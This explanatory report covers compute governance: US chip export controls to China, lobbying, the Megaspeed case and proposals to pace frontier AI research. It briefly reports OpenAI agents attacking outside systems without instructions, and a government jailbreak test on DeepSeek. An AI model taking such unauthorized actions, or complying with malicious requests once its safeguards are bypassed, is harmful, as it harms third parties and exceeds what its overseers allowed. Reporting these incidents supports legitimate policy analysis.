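Supporters of thresholds reply that the rules burden the companies they are said to protect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, that they do so once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. Its proposed threshold would rise over time so that the rules continue to apply only to frontier training runs.

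Reporting duties can also weaken a large company's position by exposing what it does in private. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that these developers also report how they divide their compute, with outside auditors checking the figures. Without such disclosures, only the company knows how much of its compute goes into building its next model.

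This argument supports reporting rules with high thresholds, since a startup pays little or nothing and learns something about its competitors. It is weaker for licenses, because a rule that burdens a company can also protect it. A developer earning billions of dollars would gladly pay $5 million a year for a license if the same requirement kept out a rival.

Moving compute from research to customers has mixed effects on how widely power is spread. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, count this as an advantage because outside access "spreads power and information about model capabilities." Startups that build products on other companies' models would probably get cheaper and more plentiful service. But they would remain customers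 of the largest developers, which could raise prices or cut them off.

### Public compute

Public compute programs, such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), could reduce the inequality directly. Europe's AI Factories open public supercomputers to startups and small companies as well as academics. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research in the state.

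These programs are small compared with private capacity. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany that hosts one of the AI Factories, has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips similar to the H100. That is 1.4% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years. At $2 per chip-hour, that entire budget would cover the rental of about 25,000 H100s for the full six years.

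JUPITER could in principle perform 10^26 operations in a little over five months, but only if a single project used the whole machine. If 100 projects shared it equally, each would have 240 chips and could perform about 5.5 × 10^23 operations in 90 days. That is enough to train a respectable small model or study a large open-weight one, but far too little to compete at the frontier. The European Commission has also announced plans for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A site using NVIDIA's Rubin chips would have at least as much computing power as 400,000 H100s, enough for serious frontier work if officials gave most of it to a few teams.

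Public compute is therefore a better remedy for the lack of outside scrutiny than for the lack of competition. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend using it for work that companies neglect, such as examining large models, improving their safety and security, and building models for neglected tropical diseases. They also want companies to give outside researchers and auditors controlled access to their systems, because a university with plenty of chips still cannot examine a model whose weights are secret.

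Governments could instead help competitors by regulating the private cloud. Vipra and Myers West point to antitrust enforcement and the nondiscrimination rules that governments have used against monopolies over other essential infrastructure. A cloud company that also builds AI might have to rent chips to rival developers on the same terms as its own AI division. This would help a startup that can pay for 40,000 chips but cannot get them, though not a university that cannot afford them.

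## Is the aim safety or national advantage?

Compute rules can protect a country's lead as well as a company's. Governments have two different reasons to control AI chips, safety and national advantage, and supporters of a particular control often appeal to both.

The *safety rationale* is that some AI development is dangerous no matter who does it, because a model that escapes human control or helps someone make a weapon can hurt people everywhere. The *national-security rationale* is that powerful AI is dangerous in a rival's hands, so a government should deny rivals the means to build it and keep its own country ahead.

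| | Safety rationale | National-security rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces controls | Anyone developing dangerous AI, including domestic companies | Rival countries and anyone who might supply them |
| What counts as success | Nobody builds a dangerous model before people can make it safe | The country's lead stays large or grows |
| How to treat rivals | Include them in an agreement, because their accidents matter too | Keep them behind |
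| If a rival accepts verified limits | Controls on it can be relaxed | Controls continue while it remains a rival |

The same rule can serve both safety and national advantage. Blocking chip sales to a country with careless developers reduces the risk of accidents and weakens its military. A government's aim is easier to see when the two aims require different policies, for example when the danger comes from its own companies.

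### What US officials said they wanted

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of policy three weeks before the United States issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. The country had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible." Officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same phrase when they briefed the public on the controls, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

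The official reasons for US controls on chip exports to China were mostly military. Officials said in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A year later they tightened the performance limits and extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that the rules kept a "clear focus on military applications." Neither announcement mentions AI accidents or loss of control.

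But the reasons officials give are incomplete evidence of their motives. Ben Buchanan has said that the White House group behind the 2022 export controls expected very powerful AI and chose a justification that did not depend on that expectation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that early concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general became concern about China in particular. Two weeks after the October 2023 controls, the Biden administration also pursued safety at home by ordering American developers to report their largest training runs.

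The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended chip controls to most of the world. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies could buy without restriction, while most other countries each had a basic cap of 50,000 advanced GPUs. That is slightly more than the 43,000 H100s in the earlier example of a large training run. A country could double its cap by aligning its export controls and security rules with U.S. rules.

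The White House wanted to prevent misuse, but it also wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails" and frontier training to stay in the United States. The rule restricted transfers of the weights of advanced closed models but let anyone publish the weights of open ones. Officials designing a rule mainly for safety would have been at least as concerned about open weights, since nobody can recall them once they are published.

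NVIDIA called the rule "sweeping overreach," according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US allies had protested against it. By then President Trump had also revoked the reporting duties for American developers, but the controls on China remained.

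### Selling chips to China

The administration then loosened some of those controls. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, but by August it had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to sell China enough that its developers would become addicted to American technology.

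Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Trump later promised to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2025, and that officials eased the licensing policy in January 2026. The chips traveled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster.

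NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

These sales are hard to explain as safety policy, since the government did not ask the buyers to limit what they developed. By allowing the sales, it also gave up part of the US lead. Revenue, trade diplomacy and the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips explain them better.

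The November 2026 rule on remote access moved back toward denial. It also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule will make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat." BIS (2026) also promised in its announcement to promote "the global adoption of American technology."

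Export controls have affected an American developer at least once. Fortune (2026) reports that they made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks in mid-2026. But the main chip controls do not limit what an American company may train in the United States. On the whole, their design and stated purposes fit the national-security rationale much better than the safety one.

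In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) see pursuing technological supremacy as a reasonable way for the United States to protect itself, despite its drawbacks. They think voluntary cooperation among allies would work best.

### Does a lead give room to slow down?

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that national advantage can serve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

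Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese developers would take the lead, run the same risks of losing control of AI, and perhaps gain military dominance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls."

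Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers and both normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, the Chinese catch up after 14 months. By then the Americans have made seven months' worth of progress, so they have gained seven months for safety work. If they slow down by only a quarter, the Chinese take 28 months to catch up, but the gain is still seven months. With a 24-month lead, the Americans could gain 24 months.

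Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that tighter controls and less copying of American models might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close race would push companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

Parrack suggests that the United States might be able to slow down without using up its lead. If a leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, it may do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability, so it could cut its research speed by almost half and still keep pace. This advantage would last only as long as the compute gap, which is why supporters of pacing care so much about export controls. Rhodium Group observes that anyone who wants to limit the speed of American development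 for safety therefore has a reason to want China slowed down too.

The argument has a gap. A national lead does not give any particular company room to slow down, because an American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer. Without an agreement or law that binds them all, a larger lead over China might only give them more chips to race each other with. Amodei recognizes this and says some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

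Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they would have less to copy if the best American models improved more slowly. A slowdown might then last longer than the lead suggests. But if Chinese developers stole the weights of the best American model, the lead could disappear immediately. Parrack therefore wants American developers to use some of the time gained to improve their security.

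Amodei has not always defended the controls mainly as a way to buy time. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, which ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes, he warned that China might "take a commanding lead on the global stage" if it got millions of chips. By late 2026, he saw the controls as a way both to buy time and to prevent that lead, and someone who cares about only one of these aims could still support the same policy.

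Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a safety reason to restrict Chinese developers in particular. But the test measured misuse, and slowing China would not have prevented the incident that most alarmed Amodei in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without instructions to do so.

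### Two opposite objections

Some critics think the controls are too hostile. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that they encourage an AI race, push China toward self-reliance and erode the trust that a safety agreement would need.

Bauschard adds that a large American lead might make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects if they thought American companies were close to AI with human-level abilities, so as to act before the advantage became permanent. There is some evidence that American progress alarms Chinese experts. After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

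Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's argument. The argument treats AI as something that might escape human control, but assumes that a Chinese government with the most advanced AI could use it as a weapon and keep it under control. The contradiction is only partial, because AI could be controllable enough to win a war and still fail catastrophically later. But if loss of control is the greater danger, it matters less which country develops the most advanced AI first.

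Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive until November 2026, objected for almost the opposite reason. He wanted China to keep buying American chips, and said that conceding its market was "a disservice to our country." If Chinese companies build their software around NVIDIA's products, the United States keeps the revenue and can threaten to cut off supplies later. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes a related argument that critics made in 2022. Chinese chip designers needed customers to become competitive but could not win them without competitive chips, and the controls gave them those customers by keeping NVIDIA out.

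Huang's argument is also about national advantage, and NVIDIA had a great deal of money at stake. The argument's weakness is that China's dependence gives the United States leverage only if a cutoff is a real possibility, and the more likely a cutoff seems, the more reason China has to become independent.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI companies, though nobody knows by how much. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Anthropic cites other Chinese executives who say a shortage of compute is holding back their models. One, at a large cloud company, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge." Anthropic competes with these companies, but the executives' statements are fairly good evidence because they contradict the Chinese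 government's claim that the controls are futile.

Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, so controls as leaky as these have not produced the long lead that Amodei's argument depends on. The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, who might otherwise have caught up or moved ahead. But they do not explain the whole gap, because American developers also had more money and earlier access to new chips.

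### Did they speed up Chinese chipmaking?

China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls. It launched a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and the industrial plan Made in China 2025 the following year. The controls did, however, give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

The loosening of controls in 2026 is a rough test of whether Chinese companies had turned to domestic chips only because they could not buy American ones. If so, they should have rushed back to American chips when sales resumed. But *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were negligible and that both governments were scrutinizing them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese government then let ByteDance and Tencent import limited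 numbers. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its US license but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

This counts against Huang's strategy, which works only if the Chinese government is willing to let its companies depend on American chips. It also fits the critics' view, because four years of controls may have convinced Chinese officials that such dependence is dangerous. The test therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

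Banning chip sales to China increases demand for Chinese chips, but banning sales of advanced chipmaking machines limits how many good chips China can make. Huawei's output is only a small fraction of NVIDIA's, and an analysis that Anthropic cites projects that this fraction will halve in 2027. So far, the controls have probably increased China's chipmaking effort more than its relative output.

### Did they damage talks on AI safety?

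When the United States introduced the controls in October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused it of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced the day after the United States issued further controls in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures." The Chinese government thus treats access to technology as part of AI governance, while US officials usually present export controls as a separate security matter.

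The two governments have kept talking anyway. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about the restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, it blamed US arms sales to Taiwan, not chip restrictions. In September 2026, around the time of a state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

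Export controls therefore do not rule out modest cooperation. The hotline came while some H200 sales were legal, but the nuclear statement came under stricter controls, so looser controls do not clearly lead to better agreements. The record contains little evidence about a treaty that limits training, because neither government has come close to one. Such a treaty would require inspections of sensitive sites and much more trust than a hotline does.

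Chinese experts are following the Western debate about slowing AI development. A commentary from Fudan University describes Anthropic's 2026 proposal that leading developers slow or pause frontier training together, and points out that the proposal came with strict limitations. A Chinese reader could reasonably notice that Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chips for China.

### Where the aims agree and conflict

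| Measure | Effect on safety | Effect on the US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Keeps dangerous models from careless or malicious users | Protects it |
| Stopping chip smuggling | Makes it easier to verify a later agreement | Protects it |
| A hotline for AI incidents | Helps both governments respond to accidents | Little effect |
| Selling more American AI chips abroad | Lets more developers train powerful models | Strengthens it commercially, but may help rivals |
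| Limiting capabilities research only in the United States | Gains time until rivals catch up | Reduces it |
| International inspections of American data centers | Help rivals trust that the United States is keeping to a limit | May expose secrets |
| Selling China chips in return for verified limits | Could bring China into an agreement | Reduces it |

The first three measures are the easiest to agree on, and both governments have reasons to want versions of them. China also wants to protect its models from theft, and an AI system that spreads across the internet could harm both countries.

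The two rationales differ most on the last measure. Suppose China offered to open all its large data centers to inspectors and keep its training runs below an agreed limit, in return for a million H200 chips. Someone who cares mainly about the American lead would refuse, but someone who cares mainly about safety might accept if inspectors could detect cheating and the United States accepted the same limit. Inspectors cannot yet reliably detect cheating in frontier training, so the trade would be risky today even on safety grounds.

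Amodei wants to keep the export controls while seeking cooperation with China. If the United States slowed its frontier AI development, China would be less exposed to American accidents and might also be less afraid of being left behind. But if the United States kept nine times as much compute as China, China would be agreeing to limits while the United States could resume at full speed whenever it chose. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan.

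## Who lobbies for and against compute controls?

NVIDIA and Anthropic both present their positions on chip sales to China as good for the United States. Both also have money at stake, as do most other organizations that lobby on compute controls. The table shows what each group mainly stands to gain or lose.

| Group | Export limits | Reporting duties | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Lose sales | Have to track buyers | May sell fewer chips |
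| Cloud companies | Lose foreign tenants, but face less competition for chips | Pay for customer checks | May have more capacity for customers |
| AI developers | Face weaker Chinese rivals, but lose Chinese customers | Reveal plans, but learn about rivals | Do less research, but so do competitors |
| Chip-equipment makers | Lose orders from Chinese factories | Little effect | May get fewer orders |
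| Governments that buy chips | Wait for licenses or go without | Have to accept foreign checks | Get better models later, but face fewer accidents |
| Security hawks | Keep rivals behind | Get evidence of smuggling | Fear losing the lead |
| Safety groups | Gain time, but may lose China's trust | Get evidence of risks | Gain time for safety research |

Chip designers have the simplest interest, which is protecting their sales. NVIDIA's licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026, and stricter limits would end them.

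Cloud companies are more divided. The November 2026 rule on remote access threatens any data center with many Chinese tenants. But the large American cloud companies could gain from a crackdown on their smaller foreign competitors, because in Rhodium Group's managed-access scenario, Chinese companies would rent from the American companies.

American equipment makers have long complained that export controls restrict them more than their Dutch and Japanese rivals. They therefore have reason to oppose new controls, but also to want any controls that exist to apply to all suppliers.

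Governments that buy chips have little say in US rules and can lose access suddenly. The remote-access rule added license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The day after it took effect, President Trump said the United States would not let data centers go to other countries "because China will take all of them." EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

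### Lobbying and campaign money

NVIDIA came late to lobbying. It reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and roughly $5 million in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported about $3 million for 2025, while Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, reported about $26 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes another jump in the third quarter of 2026, as the industry faced bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation.

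CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* attributes NVIDIA's lobbying campaign to its general counsel, Tim Teter. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) compares a $10.5 million lobbying figure with the company's filings, which name several chip bills. US law requires companies to list the subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each, so nobody outside NVIDIA can say how much of the total went to lobbying for chip sales.

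Even the full $10.5 million is small compared with the sales at stake. NVIDIA's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion a quarter, or about $10.5 million every ten hours.

Disclosures also contain little information about access. CBS News' sources said Teter spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. A chief executive's conversations with the president may matter more than anything a hired lobbyist does, but they barely affect reported spending.

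Campaign spending has been more about AI regulation in general than about chips. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who introduced New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards and chip export controls.

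### Four bills in Congress

None of the four main bills on chip controls was law at the start of December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Positions | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China | Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic for; NVIDIA against | Passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the defense bill; negotiators dropped it that December |
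| Chip Security Act | Require location checks or another security mechanism on exported chips | Security hawks for; the chip industry's trade association objects to tracking | Passed a House committee in March 2026; still in talks over the defense bill in November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales | Security hawks for; Trump's adviser David Sacks against | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 |
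| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment for China | Security hawks for; Dutch and Japanese equipment makers would lose sales | Introduced in 2026 |

The GAIN AI Act divided the technology industry because it would have moved chips from one group of customers to another. Amazon and Microsoft buy large numbers of chips and would have had priority. NVIDIA said that it already served American customers first and that the bill would restrict competition. Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

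The AI Overwatch Act would probably give Congress less power than its supporters hope. A president can veto a resolution that blocks a sale, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. But the requirement to notify Congress would make sales more public and give opponents time to organize.

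### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that it bought $4.6–4.8 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2023 onward, including more than 136,000 GPUs. If all of these GPUs were H100s, they could complete three 10^26-operation training runs in parallel in 90 days.

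The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) says that investigators asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025 and that NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed.

Teter later told Congress that he ordered the block on sales in October 2025, four months after the date in the joint statement. He also indicated that NVIDIA might not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about a block on related companies. Both points come from *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority.

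Accounts also differ about why Commerce stopped leading the case. The New York Times reported that Teter emailed the investigators in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had given NVIDIA permission to contact them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays that the agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case by the book. Some officials worried that the exchange might compromise the investigation. Commerce later suspended its work at the Justice Department's request, and prosecutors there took over.

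Rhodium Group also cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Teter contacted BIS. But the contact may not have caused the pause, because prosecutors may have had their own reasons to take over a criminal case. The joint statement says only that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection and does not mention Teter.

Teter's account supports part of the Times report. He told Congress that he had spoken to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials, and that those officials said it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. NVIDIA's lawyer could reach the head of the agency investigating an NVIDIA customer, but there is no public evidence that he learned anything about the investigation or that Kessler interfered.

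The second dispute is over whether Commerce delayed acting against Megaspeed. Commerce can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license that officials usually refuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other departments had wanted to list Megaspeed for months but that "commerce has the pen," according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce denied a report that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it. Asked about Lutnick, Trump said, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

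The case became a political crisis in November 2026, after news reports about links between NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. Huang resigned at the board's request in the second week of November.

On November 16, with Huang gone, BIS filed the rule on remote access. BIS is part of Commerce, but Rhodium Group says the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House, wrote and directed the rule. If so, the strictest chip control of Trump's second term came from officials outside the department that NVIDIA lobbied most closely.

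On November 23, Commerce announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the official notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

NVIDIA reinstated Huang, the most prominent opponent of the Trump administration's chip controls, the same day. The company said that senior US officials had given its board input and that his return posed no national security risk. Trump, who had publicly called for Huang's return, said he had convinced the board. He also said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

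Lawmakers questioned Huang on December 1 and Teter the next day. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), also by the Republican majority, Huang could not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. He named Teter as the executive responsible for export compliance.

AFP's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026) notes that Teter oversees both lobbying and compliance. One executive was therefore responsible for both obeying the export rules and trying to loosen them. NVIDIA has since created a board committee on export controls and begun looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to the board's governance committee.

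The most important revelation for compute policy may be about H200 sales to China. By the committee's account, Kessler sent Teter draft security conditions for those sales in early 2026. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits, and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies. Agencies often consult the companies they regulate, but in this case the seller represented the buyers that the conditions were meant to restrain.

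### Do supporters of controls also serve themselves?

Opponents make a similar charge against Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Sacks later described Huang's resignation as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, according to Rhodium Group.

Anthropic stands to gain from export controls. They leave fewer chips for its Chinese competitors, which sell cheaper models or give them away. Controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic relies heavily on chips from Google and Amazon, so it probably risks less by offending NVIDIA than a developer that depends on NVIDIA alone would.

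Anthropic replies that its position has cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, because it refused to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei has also said that startups are among the company's most important customers, so it would gain nothing from harming them with regulation. He kept criticizing chip sales to China after NVIDIA agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

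This is some evidence of sincerity, though a company might accept those costs in return for weaker competitors. Support for rules that bind Anthropic itself would be better evidence. Amodei's call for limits on the pace of development partly qualifies, but a limit set as a percentage of each company's compute would also help Anthropic stay among the leaders. Anthropic's motives are probably mixed, like those of Amazon and Microsoft on the GAIN AI Act. Many safety groups have no chips or models to sell, though some have the same funders as the research on compute governance.

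Anthropic was much closer to the truth than NVIDIA about chip smuggling. In May 2025, NVIDIA dismissed Anthropic's description of it as "tall tales," and Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. The Justice Department has since counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, and independent estimates of the total are far higher. This evidence does not settle whether stricter controls are wise, since they might still push China toward self-reliance.

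### Few companies to regulate, but powerful ones

A concentrated industry makes compute easier to govern because officials have only a few companies to watch. Concentration also gives those companies more reason to resist. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little. A chip control may slightly reduce a risk to everyone, but its cost falls mostly on NVIDIA and a few other companies.

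NVIDIA's size also gives it power, because a president who confronts the company puts many voters' retirement savings at risk. When NVIDIA reinstated Huang, its shares rose by roughly 34% in a day and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 5%, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

Officials also depend on such companies for information. Commerce had to ask NVIDIA who had bought its chips, and NVIDIA ran the audit that failed to find about 50,000 of them. A chip registry with independent auditors would reduce this dependence, so officials have reason to want one even if NVIDIA is honest.

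Still, governments have repeatedly imposed controls that the industry opposed. In July 2023, the chip industry's trade association publicly asked the Biden administration to hold off on further restrictions, and NVIDIA's chief executive and others lobbied officials. The administration tightened the controls three months later. The next table shows what happened after four major decisions.

| Control | What followed |
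|---|---|
| First limits on AI chips, October 2022 | NVIDIA designed slower chips for China, and officials tightened the limits a year later |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | The new administration dropped it in May |
| License requirement for the H20, April 2025 | The administration agreed to allow sales by August |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force, with public comments open until January 19, 2027 |

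The industry has had more success reversing controls than preventing them. A small group of determined officials can issue an export rule quickly, as happened in 2022 and apparently again in 2026, but the president can later undo it just as quickly. The November 2026 rule also appeared while NVIDIA was unusually weak, which may have affected its timing, but Morrison Foerster says observers had generally expected some of its changes.

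The law firm now advises companies to consider commenting on the rule's hardware threshold and on how officials add up linked data centers. Raising the threshold tenfold, for example, would let a data center supply Chinese companies with about 7,600 H100s without a license, instead of 760, and few people outside the industry would notice. If Congress wrote the limits into law, a president could not loosen them alone, so security hawks have good reason to keep pushing their bills and NVIDIA has good reason to keep fighting them.

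## What part does compute play in plans to make AI safe?

Companies and officials argue mostly about who may have chips and who must report on them. But control over compute reduces risk only if it leads people to do something else, such as testing models, fixing software or slowing AI development together. Plans differ on what that step is, and each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

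| Plan | From compute control to lower risk | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A threshold picks out the largest models, developers test them, and they fix or withhold the dangerous ones | Dangers appear first in models trained with the most compute, and the tests find them |
| Buying time for defenses | Few companies can build the newest models, and defenders use these models before attackers can | Defenders use the time, and defenses exist for them to build |
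| Slowing the frontier | Less compute goes to capabilities research, so safety researchers and lawmakers have longer to prepare | Research needs compute, and safety work slows less than other work |
| Verifying an agreement | Countries count chips and check their use, so each can slow down without having to trust the others | Hidden chips are too few to matter |

Laws in Europe, California and New York already use compute thresholds to help determine which AI models they cover. The 2026 proposals are mostly meant to slow frontier AI development, and some supporters see a slowdown as a first step toward an international agreement.

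*Pacing* means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Lifland and colleagues recount that in late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about the automation of AI research, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress might accelerate until people can no longer follow it, which forecasters call an *intelligence explosion*.

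### Counting and capping research compute

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published the most detailed plan for using compute to control the pace of AI development. In it, Larsen and Dean propose that companies first publish a verified account of how they use their chips, then move much of their compute out of capabilities research.

A company produces the account by logging every job on its chips. Each entry records who started the job, what type of chip it ran on and how many chip-hours it took. For a research job, the log also points to the code and data. For a customer's job, it shows which model the customer used and whether the company will train on the results. If an AI agent starts further jobs, the log links them to the agent.

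The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. The category covers experimenting with new methods, preparing data, training models, and running the AI agents that help with all of these. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define it precisely.

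Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the totals and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did *not* count as capabilities research, selected at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor checks the whole account.

The next table shows their example of a company before and after pacing.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
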